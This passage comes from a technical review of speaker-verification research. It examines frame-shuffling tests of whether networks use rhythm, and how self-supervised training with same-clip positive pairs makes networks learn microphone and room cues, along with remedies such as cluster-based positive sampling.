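Rhythm is a legitimate cue to who is speaking, but Carbonneau and colleagues could recover little of it from speaker embeddings. Their regression doesn't show how much a network relies on the order of sounds in general, because order also carries information they did not measure, such as how one speech sound runs into the next. A more direct test is to scramble the order and measure how the error rate changes.

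### What the researchers expected

Each column of a spectrogram, called a frame, captures the timbre of a single moment. Melody, stress, pauses and speaking rate appear only in the sequence of frames. Many researchers assumed that deep networks learn from this sequence, since convolutional filters can span several frames and recurrent networks process frames in order.

One of these researchers was Thilo Stadelmann, a computer scientist in Zurich. In a lecture, *Deep-learning-based speaker recognition* (Stadelmann, 2021), he traced the idea to a 2009 study he wrote with Bernd Freisleben. They had predicted that modelling the sequence properly would cut errors by a factor of about ten. By 2018, his group had a recurrent network that improved results on clean speech by about that much, and it worked best at the segment length predicted in 2009. The group concluded that the network was capturing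 prosody, but had not tested this directly.

Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) still assume that speaker models use prosody. In *Beyond Short Segments*, they attribute poor performance on clips under three seconds partly to missing prosodic contours, which they describe as essential for a stable embedding.

### The procedure

Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2024) tested the assumption in *Deep neural networks for automatic speaker recognition do not learn supra-segmental temporal features*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. "Supra-segmental" means extending over more than one speech sound. They prepared the input in three ways. Suppose an utterance has eight frames, A to H, and the network takes four at a time:

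- **Intact:** cut out four neighbouring frames, such as C D E F.
- **Shuffled within the segment:** cut out the same four and put them in random order, such as E C F D.
- **Shuffled within the utterance:** shuffle all eight frames, then cut out four, such as H C A F.

Shuffling the frames changes their order but not their contents. A one-second segment has about 100 frames, and after shuffling, on average only one pair of neighbouring frames remains next to each other in the original order.

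The researchers trained a separate version of each network on each kind of input, then tested every version on all three kinds. They used a simple convolutional network, the recurrent network from 2018, a 34-layer ResNet, and Fast ResNet-34, a baseline in the VoxCeleb competitions. Every result is an average over five runs. On TIMIT, they trained on 462 speakers and tested on the other 168, pairing each test sentence with every other.

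### How to read the grid

These are the EERs of the convolutional network on TIMIT:

| Training input | Test: intact | Test: shuffled within segment | Test: shuffled within utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | **6.38%** | 11.90% | 12.02% |
| Shuffled within segment | 8.16% | **5.78%** | 5.33% |
| Shuffled within utterance | 8.55% | 6.12% | **5.55%** |

The bold diagonal shows whether order is *needed*, because these networks were trained and tested on the same kind of input. If order contributed something irreplaceable, the intact version would have the lowest EER, but here it has the highest.

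The top row shows that a network trained on normal speech depends on order, in the sense that shuffling the test recordings nearly doubles its EER. But the network was not trained on shuffled speech, and unfamiliar input can cause errors regardless of what information it lacks.

The left column helps to judge that effect. A network trained on shuffled frames could not learn from their order, yet its EER rises from 5.78% to 8.16% on intact speech. Intact recordings contain everything the shuffled ones do and more, so this rise must come from the mismatch between training and test data. Neururer and colleagues give the same explanation for the top row. One cannot simply subtract one rise from the other, though, because the mismatch may do more harm in one direction than in the other.

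The next table reduces each grid to three cells, using only shuffling within the segment:

| Data and network | Intact throughout | Only the test shuffled | Shuffled throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, convolutional | 6.38% | 11.90% | 5.78% |
| TIMIT, recurrent | 3.53% | 3.90% | 3.54% |
| TIMIT, ResNet | 4.96% | 9.21% | 5.80% |
| TIMIT, Fast ResNet-34 | 12.20% | 20.47% | 8.95% |
| VoxCeleb, convolutional | 25.75% | 36.96% | 28.50% |
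| VoxCeleb, recurrent | 20.67% | 30.00% | 26.58% |
| VoxCeleb, ResNet | 12.49% | 32.19% | 20.36% |
| VoxCeleb, Fast ResNet-34 | 2.39% | 23.45% | 6.60% |

### On TIMIT, order hardly mattered

The recurrent network's result is the most striking, because its success was the one that had seemed to come from prosody. It did equally well when trained on shuffled speech, and shuffling only the test recordings raised its EER by less than half a percentage point. The ResNet was an exception. It did 0.84 points better with intact speech, a difference several times larger than the variation between its runs.

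Neururer and colleagues also tried a simple model that stores each speaker's average level at each frequency. Shuffling does not change an average, so this model cannot use order. It still outperformed the convolutional network, although they give no error rate for the simple model. An average spectrum reflects the recording equipment as well as the voice, but TIMIT's uniform recording conditions limit that effect.

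Results for a second task, speaker clustering, agree with this but add little evidence because the error measure is coarse. The researchers gave the software two utterances from each of 40 speakers and had it group the 80 utterances by voice, so a single mistake is 1.25%. The recurrent network averaged one mistake per run with intact speech, and made one mistake across five runs when trained and tested on shuffled segments.

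Frame order may still have contributed something even when the error rate is the same with and without shuffling. Shuffling also creates a new version of each segment every time the network trains on it, which makes the training data harder to memorise. This may explain why Fast ResNet-34, a network designed for a far larger collection, did so much better on TIMIT with shuffled frames. For the recurrent network, a small gain from the extra variety could have offset a small loss from the missing order.

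### On VoxCeleb, it mattered more

The researchers then trained on VoxCeleb2 and tested on VoxCeleb1. All four networks now did best with intact speech, and shuffling throughout raised the EER by a larger percentage in the more accurate networks. The EER rose by 11% for the convolutional network, 29% for the recurrent one and 63% for the ResNet. It nearly tripled for Fast ResNet-34, the only network with a competitive error rate.

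Shuffling only the test frames raised Fast ResNet-34's EER by 21 points. A network retrained on shuffled frames reached an EER of 6.60% on shuffled speech, so missing information accounts for only about 4 of those points. The other 17 arose because the original network had adapted to ordered speech and could not use the information that remained.

Neururer and colleagues suggest that harder recordings lead networks to use the sequence of frames because single frames are no longer enough. The amount of data is another possible explanation. VoxCeleb2 has 13 times as many training speakers as the TIMIT set, and in Marty and colleagues' compression account, a larger dataset can favor learning a more complex rule. Because the experiment changed both difficulty and quantity, training on a TIMIT-sized part of VoxCeleb2 would help separate their effects.

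The title's claim that deep networks "do not learn" these features therefore fits TIMIT much better than VoxCeleb. The paper's conclusion is limited to networks trained on clean data. In his lecture, Stadelmann made a still milder claim about VoxCeleb, presenting the result as a sign that using the sequence helps when there is more noise. Even that goes beyond the evidence, since the networks may have used something in the sequence other than rhythm.

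### Rhythm or transitions?

Shuffling single frames destroys rhythm and melody, but also the transitions between speech sounds. In "why", the resonances of the vocal tract glide for a tenth of a second or more, and people differ in how they make this movement. A network that relied on such glides could therefore lose accuracy on shuffled speech even if it had learned nothing about rhythm. Even a filter that only averages neighbouring frames to reduce noise would work less well, because those frames no longer belong to the same sound.

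Carbonneau and colleagues' results on speech rate make transitions the likelier explanation for much of the VoxCeleb drop. To test it, an auditor can change the order in ways that do more damage to one property than the other:

| Change to the recording | Transitions between sounds | Rhythm and melody |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single frames | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Shuffle blocks of 200 milliseconds | Mostly intact | Destroyed beyond the length of a block |
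| Reverse each 50-millisecond piece in place | Disturbed | Mostly intact |

Block shuffling breaks a one-second segment in only four places. The in-place reversal is a complementary control. Studies cited in *Temporal Resolution Needed for Auditory Communication* found that it leaves speech largely intelligible, so it evidently preserves the slower pattern of syllables.

As with single frames, the auditor has to retrain the network on each kind of input. If a network had an EER of 2.4% on intact speech, 2.5% with shuffled blocks and 6% with reversed pieces, it would rely on transitions far more than rhythm. If the EER were instead 6% with shuffled blocks and 2.5% with reversed pieces, rhythm or melody would be the better explanation. Trying several block lengths would show at what timescale order begins to matter. Segments of several seconds would be better than one-second segments, which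 hold only five blocks. Neururer and colleagues did not run either control.

Developers already shuffle blocks for purposes other than testing. *NVC-Net* (2021), a system that converts one voice into another, shuffles pieces of roughly 0.4 seconds before they reach its speaker encoder, so that the embedding contains less of what the person said. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised speaker verification using regularized distillation framework* (2022) shuffles at a scale of 50 frames to make embeddings insensitive to order, which Neururer and colleagues treat as a failing.

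Another option is to play the whole recording backwards, which keeps the length of every sound but reverses all transitions and melodies. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) tested several pretrained speech models this way and concluded that three of them encode the order of speech sounds, which makes them vulnerable to reversal. People cope with reversal fairly well. In a small listening test with six speakers in *REWIND* (2025), listeners matched a normal recording to the same person's reversed speech 80.3% of the time.

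### Removing timbre instead

If networks neglect rhythm because timbre is easier to learn, making timbre useless might force them to learn rhythm. Neururer and colleagues tried this on TIMIT in two ways.

Noise-vocoding divides speech into frequency bands and replaces the sound in each with noise that follows the original's changes in loudness. With only four bands, most of the timbre disappears but the timing remains. Resynthesis removed more of the speaker's timbre by having a speech synthesiser read every sentence in the same artificial voice, while copying each speaker's loudness and the duration of each speech sound.

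| Network | Vocoded, intact | Vocoded, shuffled | Resynthesised, intact | Resynthesised, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 32.56% | 31.23% | 46.24% | 45.66% |
| Recurrent | 19.34% | 21.04% | 40.39% | 41.53% |
| ResNet | 21.12% | 23.32% | 40.33% | 41.59% |
| Fast ResNet-34 | 24.72% | 21.24% | 39.06% | 40.36% |

"Shuffled" again means shuffled within the segment in both training and testing. Keeping the order intact now helped the recurrent network and the ResNet in both cases, and Fast ResNet-34 on the resynthesised speech, but never by more than about two points. With a single artificial voice, all four networks performed close to chance.

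The last column also reveals a weakness of the shuffling test. Neururer and colleagues assume that shuffled segments contain no supra-segmental information. But if every speaker has the same voice and the frames are in random order, nothing should be left to tell speakers apart and the EER should be 50%. Three of the networks got to between 40% and 42%. They must have used something that survives shuffling, such as the mix of loud and quiet frames or the share of frames that each sound takes up. Someone who draws out vowels produces more vowel frames, and shuffling does not change their number. (Loudness may also reflect how far someone sat from the microphone.)

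Single frames may also contain other traces of prosody. *Revisiting MFCCs* (2025) compared a common set of single-frame spectral features with the pitch and energy of the same frames, using shuffled sequences as the control, and reports evidence that the spectral features are coupled with pitch and energy. Shuffling therefore tests whether a network relies on temporal order, and a network whose performance does not drop could still be using some prosodic information.

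The poor results with resynthesised speech are also hard to interpret without knowing how well any method could do. According to Stadelmann's lecture, the early tests cut recordings into one-second pieces and averaged their embeddings, so a network never had more than a few syllables at once. Neururer and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for other segment lengths. Still, 462 training speakers may be too few for a network to learn a subtle cue. A useful control would be a set of artificial speakers who differ only in rhythm, by a large and known amount. If a network could not learn to separate them, the problem would be the network or its training, not a lack of information in the recordings.

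### Transformers and later tests

Neururer and colleagues suggested that transformers with large-scale pretraining might make better use of the order of sounds in time. Two of Stadelmann's students tested this in a bachelor's thesis, *Prosodic Feature Modelling in Transformers for Speaker Verification* (Bosshard and Fassbind, 2024). They pretrained a transformer on 5,734 hours of audio by hiding most of each spectrogram and having the model reconstruct the hidden part. They then fine-tuned it on 9,593 speakers.

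They also pretrained a copy on shuffled frames, which confirmed that shuffling removes sequential information. This copy learned only to fill each gap with the average of the visible frames. When it had to choose from 390 candidates the right content for a gap, its loss settled at log(390), or 5.97, the value for random guessing.

After five passes through the fine-tuning data, the model trained only on shuffled frames had an EER of 7.84% on shuffled speech, while the model trained only on intact speech had an EER of 10.63% on intact speech. This matches the TIMIT pattern, and the thesis's abstract presents it as the main finding.

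A late experiment undermines that conclusion. When Bosshard and Fassbind fine-tuned the intact model for 14 passes instead of five, its EER fell to 6.54% on intact speech and was 19.61% on shuffled speech, so the first comparison had probably stopped too early. They ran out of time to train a shuffled model for equally long, so it remains unknown whether order was needed. Longer training also does not fully explain the result, because another version with a different output layer trained for 30 passes on intact speech and still did better on shuffled speech (11.26%) than on intact speech (13.75%).

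When only the test recordings were shuffled, the 14-pass model gave pairs of different speakers an average cosine similarity of 0.913, up from 0.425 on intact speech and close to the 0.972 for pairs from the same speaker. Shuffled recordings therefore had similar embeddings regardless of who was speaking. This would be expected if the embeddings mainly reflected how odd the recordings sounded, which would obscure the differences between voices even if the model had never used rhythm. An auditor who shuffles only the test recordings should therefore check the average scores as well as the EER. All of these figures come from 100 speakers who were also in the fine-tuning data, so they provide little evidence about new speakers.

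Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full grid on newer networks. The closest later work is *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Volker Dellwo, with the original. The researchers trained six networks on normal speech and tested them on distorted VoxCeleb1 recordings. They replaced every sample of the sound wave with +1 or −1 according to its sign, which removes all variation in loudness but leaves speech fairly intelligible. The average EER rose from 3.2% to 26.3%. Restoring the slow rise and fall in loudness, which carries much of the rhythm of syllables, lowered it only to 25.0%. Restoring the fast detail of the wave instead lowered it to 15.3%.

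This suggests that the loudness contour contributes little to these networks' decisions, at least when the rest of the signal is badly distorted. It tests only part of rhythm, because the distorted speech keeps the duration of every sound. The mismatch problem also applies here, since none of the networks had trained on distorted speech. In one closely matched pair, the distortion raised the EER to 29.7% for a network that takes the raw sound wave as input, but only to 17.1% for one that takes a type of spectrogram. The drop in performance depends partly on how much of the distortion the input format smooths away.

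Topbas and colleagues also found that confidence intervals were typically six times wider when they resampled speakers instead of individual trials. Neururer and colleagues give only the variation between training runs on the same test speakers, so the small differences they report are less certain than they look.

### Is it cheating?

The preference for easily learned features described earlier is enough to explain why the models neglect rhythm. Neururer and colleagues call this neglect "deep cheating". ZHAW, the university where two of them work, announced that the models "deliberately take the easiest route", but networks have no such intentions.

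Timbre that comes from a speaker's anatomy generally still identifies that person in a new room or on a new phone, so "shortcut" is also the wrong word for relying on it, at least for verification. The TIMIT result is closer to the suppression of a legitimate feature. Relying on timbre would be a shortcut if what seemed to be the speaker's timbre were partly the effect of the microphone. Shuffling cannot reveal this, because a microphone colours every frame in the same way.

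How much a network loses by ignoring rhythm depends on how well rhythm identifies speakers. In *Rhythm Features for Speaker Identification*, Mehlman, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer only on transcripts in which each letter is repeated for as long as it lasts. It identified the right speaker among 1,166 audiobook readers 39% of the time, but among 1,251 VoxCeleb celebrities only 3% of the time. Chance is about 0.1% in both cases. They attribute the gap to people varying their rhythm more when they speak spontaneously than when they read. The audiobook figure may also be inflated, because clips from the same book could appear in both the training and test data, and the letters reveal something about the words.

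Adding the rhythm features to ordinary speaker embeddings slightly lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, from a baseline already between 96% and 99.8%. A bank with clear recordings may therefore lose very little accuracy with a network that makes little use of rhythm. Such a network also avoids a cue that changes with mood and situation.

Ignoring rhythm matters more when timbre is unreliable. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024), in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, showed that the durations of speech sounds can reveal a speaker's identity even after software has disguised the voice. Their follow-up, *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025), verified speakers more accurately by accounting for the sounds around each speech sound. An evaluator who used only a timbre-based network could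 wrongly conclude that such a disguise protects the speaker.

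## Positive pairs from one recording and the learning of microphone and room

Shuffling cannot show whether a network relies on the microphone and room. The clearest evidence that some do comes from networks trained without speaker labels. Developers want to train this way because unlabelled speech is plentiful, while labelling it by ear is slow and unreliable. In *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition*, Huh, Heo and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether the recordings in each of 2,000 VoxCeleb pairs had the same speaker. Crowdworkers had an EER of 26.5%, and the researchers, who had years of experience in the field, had an EER of 15.8%.

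### Where the pairs come from

Self-supervised training uses no speaker labels, so the developer cannot tell which clips share a speaker. The developer can usually assume, though, that a short clip has only one speaker, and therefore cuts both segments of a positive pair from the same clip and takes the negatives from other clips.

The two halves share a voice, but also a room, a microphone and the video's compression. The negatives nearly always differ in all of these. VoxCeleb2 has 1,092,009 clips from 145,569 videos, so in a random batch of 256 clips, about one clip in 650 has another from the same video in its batch. These are the conditions in the first row of the earlier InfoNCE calculation, where an encoder that recognised only rooms had the same loss as one that recognised only voices.

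Developers make the channel a less reliable cue by adding different background noise and a different simulated room echo to each half, a step called augmentation. Both halves still contain the original noise and echo after augmentation and the usual rescaling of each frequency row, so the model can still use the channel as a cue.

### Taking the positive from another recording

If the shared recording causes the problem, taking positives from different recordings should help. Lepage and Dehak (2025) tested this in *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling*, using VoxCeleb2's speaker labels only to take each anchor's positive from a different video of the same person. They trained ECAPA-TDNN networks in the usual way for 80 or 100 epochs, then for 20 more with positives from either the same recording or a different video. The table gives the EERs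 on VoxCeleb1-O.

| Training method | Positive from the same clip | Positive from another recording | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 6.30% | 1.72% | 73% |
| MoCo | 6.20% | 1.75% | 72% |
| SwAV | 7.97% | 4.38% | 45% |
| VICReg | 7.70% | 4.52% | 41% |
| DINO | 3.07% | 2.36% | 23% |

SimCLR and MoCo both use a contrastive loss, and MoCo adds a long queue of negatives saved from earlier batches. The other three methods don't use negative pairs. SwAV predicts which cluster the other half belongs to. VICReg pulls positives together while keeping the dimensions of the embedding varied and uncorrelated. DINO trains a student network to predict the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

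A network of the same design trained on speaker labels had an EER of 1.34%. Changing the positives closed 92% of SimCLR's gap to that network, but only 41% of DINO's. DINO's gap was much smaller to begin with, and DINO was also trained with more varied augmentation, longer segments and a different optimiser. The comparison does not show which of these differences makes DINO less dependent on the choice of positives.

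The improvement also occurs with a smaller network. Lepage and Dehak (2026) repeated the comparison in their review of the field, *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, using Fast ResNet-34, which has 1.4 million parameters instead of 22.5 million. SimCLR's EER fell from 9.05% to 3.66%, and MoCo's from 8.49% to 3.73%.

### Are false negatives to blame?

Another flaw of training without labels is that a negative may come from the same speaker as the anchor, in which case the loss pushes apart two embeddings of the same voice. If 5,994 speakers are equally frequent and MoCo's queue holds 32,768 negatives, the probability of at least one such false negative is 1 − (1 − 1/5,994)^32,768, or 99.6%, though the expected number is only five or six.

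Even a few false negatives could matter at MoCo's low temperature of 0.03. A negative with a cosine similarity of 0.6 has about 17 million times the weight of one at 0.1, so a single false negative could outweigh thousands of true ones.

False negatives are a minor cause of the poor performance. When Lepage and Dehak used the labels to remove all of them, MoCo's EER fell only from 8.49% to 7.92%, whereas using positives from other recordings lowered it to 3.73%. With four other queue lengths, removing false negatives lowered the EER by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

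### Training without added noise and echo

If the network matches the two halves by their channel, removing the augmentation should make it much worse. Lepage and Dehak tried this with Fast ResNet-34:

| Training method | No augmentation | Noise and echo added |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 23.11% | 9.05% |
| MoCo | 20.27% | 8.49% |
| SwAV | 30.29% | 11.82% |
| VICReg | 30.02% | 11.33% |
| DINO | 28.91% | 6.04% |
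| Speaker labels | 2.33% | 2.95% |

The network trained on speaker labels did slightly better without augmentation. This counts against the idea that noise and echo help simply by making any network more robust. Training with labels already groups each speaker's recordings from many real rooms, so simulated rooms add little. In self-supervised training, only augmentation makes the channel differ between the two halves of a pair.

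Overlap between the two segments could exaggerate the effect. The software drew both at random from the clip, so they could share a stretch of sound, and without augmentation a network could match them by it. But Huh and colleagues' earlier experiment used the same network design with segments that never overlapped. Its EER, averaged over three runs, was 25.37% without augmentation and 9.56% with noise and echo on both segments, so overlap is not needed to explain the large difference.

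In the same experiment, adding simulated echo lowered the EER further than noise alone. With only noise added to both halves, the EER was 14.73%. Echo made a larger difference on VOiCES, a collection recorded through distant microphones in noisy rooms, where the EER was 18.82% with noise alone and 5.65% with noise and echo. Part of that gain may come from training on speech that sounds more like the test recordings, which would reduce domain shift without removing a shortcut.

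### The Speaker-to-Recording Ratio

Error rates do not show directly how much an embedding reflects the recording. Lepage and Dehak measure this with the Speaker-to-Recording Ratio (SRR). They first sort the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around a chosen number of centres, using as many clusters as there are speakers. They then compare how well the clusters match the speakers and how well they match the recordings:

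SRR = NMI(clusters, speakers) / NMI(clusters, recordings)

NMI stands for normalised mutual information:

NMI(A, B) = 2 × I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B))

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a label. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one label saves in identifying the other.

Suppose Anna and Ben each make one recording in a kitchen and one in a church, and each recording yields two clips. Identifying a clip's speaker takes 1 bit, and identifying its recording takes 2 bits. If k-means puts Anna's four clips in one cluster and Ben's four in the other, the cluster identifies the speaker completely, so the NMI with speakers is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. The cluster also narrows four possible recordings to two, which gives 1 bit of information, so the NMI with recordings is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. The ratio of the speaker NMI to the recording NMI is 1.5.

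| First cluster (the second holds the rest) | NMI with speakers | NMI with recordings | SRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Anna's clips | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Anna's clips and one from Ben's kitchen | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| Anna's clips and both from Ben's kitchen | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| All the kitchen clips | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In the review, taking positives from other recordings raised the ratio by 8% on average across the five training methods. Among the networks trained on same-clip pairs, DINO had the highest ratio, which is consistent with its smaller improvement in EER.

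An 8% gain is large for this ratio, which has a narrow range. On VoxCeleb2, identifying one of 5,994 speakers takes up to 12.55 bits, and identifying one of 145,569 recordings takes up to 17.15. If all speakers and recordings were equally common, a perfect grouping by speaker would score (12.55 + 17.15) / (2 × 12.55) = 1.18. In the 2025 experiments, SimCLR's ratio was about 1.01 after ordinary training and about 1.09 after training with positives from other clusters, a method described below. The increase is nearly half the difference between 1.01 and the 1.18 of a perfect grouping.

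Lepage and Dehak interpret the starting value of 1.01 as equal amounts of information about speaker and recording. The ratio does not support this reading, because each recording belongs to one speaker. All information about the speaker is therefore also information about the recording, and even the perfect grouping in the example has an NMI of 0.67 with recordings.

The ratio can also change for reasons other than the channel. In the second row of the table, only one of Ben's two kitchen clips is in the right cluster. The room cannot explain the error, since both clips were recorded there, yet the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.18. Training that only groups speakers more accurately can therefore raise the ratio. An auditor who uses it should report both NMI values and compare only networks tested on the same clips with the same number of clusters.

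### Finding other recordings without labels

Without speaker labels, a developer can use a partly trained network to find positives from other recordings. *Self-Supervised Learning with Cluster-Aware-DINO for High-Performance Robust Speaker Verification* (2023) clusters the network's embeddings, assumes that all clips in a cluster have the same speaker, and draws the positive from the anchor's cluster. But if the embeddings partly reflect the channel, many clips in that cluster may come from the anchor's own recording.

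Self-Supervised Positive Sampling, which Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, describe in its short form, looks in a neighbouring cluster instead. It works as follows:

1. Train the network in the usual way, with both halves of each positive pair from one clip.
2. Compute a reference embedding for every training clip from a four-second segment without added noise or echo. Store these in a memory queue and update them as training continues.
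3. At the start of each further pass through the data, sort the reference embeddings into 25,000 clusters with k-means.
4. For each anchor, find the cluster whose centre is closest to the centre of the anchor's own cluster. Pick a clip from it at random as the "pseudo-positive".
5. Look up that clip's embedding in a second memory queue, which holds recent embeddings of positives, and use it in the loss in place of the usual positive.
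6. If the second queue does not contain it, fall back on a positive from the anchor's own clip.

The second queue saves the network from processing an extra clip for every anchor. In the experiments it held 25,000 embeddings, about 2% of the training clips. If the software drew evenly from every clip in the neighbouring cluster, most of the clips it drew would not be in the queue, and it would have to fall back. The size of the improvement suggests that this does not happen, so anyone reproducing the method should check how the draw works and count the fallbacks.

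#### The number of clusters

Lepage and Dehak chose the number of clusters by training SimCLR with Fast ResNet-34 for ten further passes. This training gave an EER of 9.41% with positives from the same clip and 3.93% with positives chosen by label.

| Clusters | Positive from the same cluster | From the nearest other cluster | From one of the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6.63% | – | – |
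| 25,000 | 7.30% | 5.80% | 6.85% |
| 50,000 | 7.75% | 6.27% | 6.15% |
| 100,000 | 8.25% | 7.07% | 6.58% |
| 150,000 | 8.29% | 7.54% | 6.92% |

When the positive comes from the anchor's own cluster, using more clusters raises the EER back towards 9.41%. The clusters are smaller, so the positive more often comes from the anchor's own recording.

With 25,000 clusters, each speaker has about four. The nearest other cluster has a good chance of containing the same person in another recording, but the five nearest will usually include other people. With 150,000 clusters, each speaker has about 25, so it is safer to include clusters further away, and the EER was lower with the five nearest than with the nearest alone.

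Lepage and Dehak also tried picking the positive from the 50 clips nearest to the anchor, without clusters. This lowered the EER only to 8.15%. About half of the chosen clips had the right speaker, and about a quarter came from the anchor's own recording, so only about a quarter had the right speaker in a different recording. Using the centre of a cluster as the positive, instead of a real clip from it, gave EERs above 11%, worse than not using the method.

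#### Results on the larger network

With ECAPA-TDNN, the method brought SimCLR almost level with DINO:

| Source of the positive | SimCLR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Same clip | 6.30% | 3.07% |
| Same cluster (6,000 clusters) | 2.90% | 2.78% |
| Nearest other cluster (25,000 clusters) | 2.57% | 2.53% |
| Another recording, chosen by label | 1.72% | 2.36% |

Without any labels, taking positives from neighbouring clusters gave SimCLR 81% of the improvement it got from labels, and gave DINO 76%. Most of the gain came from taking positives from a different clip than the anchor's, since the simpler same-cluster version already reached 2.90% with SimCLR.

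The researchers chose the settings on VoxCeleb1-O, the list they also used to report these results, so the figures may be slightly too favourable. But SimCLR's EER also fell by about half on the harder VoxCeleb1-H list, from 10.98% to 5.56%, and tuning on VoxCeleb1-O probably explains little of that drop.

The method also made augmentation almost unnecessary. Removing the added noise and echo raised SimCLR's EER from 6.30% to 15.00% with same-clip positives, but only from 2.57% to 2.77% with positives from neighbouring clusters. Real differences between recordings apparently provided the variation that augmentation would otherwise simulate.

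Besides using better pairs, researchers can improve self-supervised training by changing how the network learns its targets. SDPN, a method in the same family as DINO, does this, and the 2026 review lists its EER as 1.80%.

### When the neighbours are the wrong people

Self-Supervised Positive Sampling assumes that ordinary training arranges the embeddings in a particular order around each anchor:

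cosine with the same recording ≥ cosine with the same speaker in another recording ≥ cosine with another speaker

We would expect the first inequality from a network that has partly learned the channel. The second holds only if the network has not learned the channel too well. If it relies mainly on the room, Anna in the kitchen will be closer to Ben in the kitchen than to Anna in the church. The method may then choose Ben as Anna's positive, and training will pull together two voices that share a room, which would strengthen the shortcut instead of removing it.

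The search is also least likely to pair the recordings that most need to be brought together, because a speaker's recordings can lie so far apart that it never connects them. Lepage and Dehak plotted the embeddings of ten speakers and found that some groups of clips from the same person stayed separate even after the new training. They attribute this to strong acoustic differences that had already separated the speaker's clips before the method began.

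Whether the assumption holds also depends on the collection. VoxCeleb2 has about 24 videos per speaker, so most anchors have suitable partners. In a collection of helpline calls, where most people call once, the nearest other cluster would usually contain someone else. Before relying on the method, a developer could have people label a small sample of the pseudo-positives and count how many have the right speaker and a different recording. Lepage and Dehak tracked both proportions with VoxCeleb2's labels.

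Training can tolerate some positives from the wrong speaker. In *Self-Supervised Training of Speaker Encoder with Multi-Modal Diverse Positive Pairs*, Tao, Lee and colleagues (2022) started with one clip per cluster and halved the number of clusters whenever performance stopped improving. The larger clusters supplied more varied positives but also more wrong ones. On a set with about 4,100 speakers, 90% of the positives came from the right speaker at 12,500 clusters and 40% at 1,500. The EER was lowest in between, at about 3,100 clusters.

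### How much of the improvement comes from the channel?

SimCLR's fall from 6.30% to 1.72% cannot be attributed to the channel shortcut alone. As Tao and colleagues point out, two segments of one clip also share a topic, an emotion and the speaker's state. A positive from another video can differ in all of these, and the speaker may be years older. Training on such pairs discourages the network from relying on any of these shared traits. Choosing the pairs by label also adds supervision, because the labels show which videos contain the same person.

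The supervision is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since SimCLR achieved much of it with neighbouring clusters and no labels. An experiment by Tao and colleagues also supports this. They used labels throughout, so every positive had the right speaker, and gave each anchor one fixed partner from another clip. Networks trained on partners far from the anchor did much better than networks trained on close ones, although both had the same number of pairs, so variety within the pairs matters in its own right. However, the researchers measured distance with a separately trained speaker network, and this measure does not separate changes of room from changes in the speaker's mood.

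Their work with faces has a similar limitation. On 100,000 VoxCeleb2 clips, finding positives by voice alone lowered the EER from 9.64% to 8.81%, while finding them by voice and face together lowered it from 8.86% to 4.68%. A person's face does not depend on the microphone, so it can link recordings that sound very different. Using faces also matched speakers more accurately, and either effect could have lowered the EER.

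The augmentation experiments isolate the channel better, because added noise and echo leave the speaker's words, mood and age unchanged. They show that self-supervised training performs very badly when nothing disturbs the shared channel, but not how much of the error remaining after augmentation comes from the channel.

A developer could measure the channel's effect by recording each speaker through several microphones at once, placed at different distances. The anchor and the positive would be different segments of the same session. In one version of the training, both segments would come from the same microphone, and in the other, they would come from different microphones. The words, mood and day would be the same in both versions, so a difference in EER would come from the channel.

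The test trials matter as much as the training pairs. To measure how often a network accepts the wrong speaker because two recordings were made in the same room, a developer would have to run the crossed trials described earlier on networks trained with each kind of positive pair.

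## Comparing a model's similarity scores with human listeners

Researchers usually score voice clones with speaker-verification networks because listening tests are slow and expensive. *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (2022) describes judging likeness as closely resembling verification. Researchers tend to pick the network with the lowest EER, assuming that a better verifier also judges likeness better. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption in September 2026.

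A speaker verifier's similarity scores may not match human judgments. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a verifier can tell speakers apart without capturing every cue that a voice clone should reproduce. Similarity is also a matter of degree, and a perfect verifier could give the same low score to two strangers who sound very similar and two who sound completely different.

Similarity scores and listeners' ratings sometimes disagree. *VoiceStar* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a WavLM-based verifier to compare its voice-cloning system with others on audiobook sentences. VoiceStar had an average similarity of 0.63 and a rival, F5-TTS, had 0.65. Listeners rated each clone's likeness to the speaker against a genuine recording, on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave VoiceStar 0.60 and F5-TTS 0.12, each with a margin of error of about 0.2.

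### What the two kinds of loss reward

The study's main comparison is between classification losses with a margin and prototypical losses. For one recording, AM-Softmax is

loss = −log [ e^(s(c_own − m)) / ( e^(s(c_own − m)) + Σ e^(s·c_j) ) ]

Here c_own is the cosine between the embedding and its own speaker's direction, c_j is the cosine between the embedding and another speaker's direction, and the sum covers all the other training speakers. The margin is m, and the fixed scale s plays the same role as 1/τ in InfoNCE. AAM-Softmax replaces c_own − m with cos(θ + m), where θ is the angle whose cosine is c_own.

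Suppose a recording has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with its own speaker and 0.4 with a soundalike. With a scale of 30, and counting only these two speakers, the loss is 0.0001 without a margin and 0.049 with a margin of 0.2. With the margin, training keeps separating two speakers that the network can already tell apart.

The angular prototypical loss is

loss = −log [ e^(w·cos(x, p_own)) / Σ e^(w·cos(x, p_k)) ]

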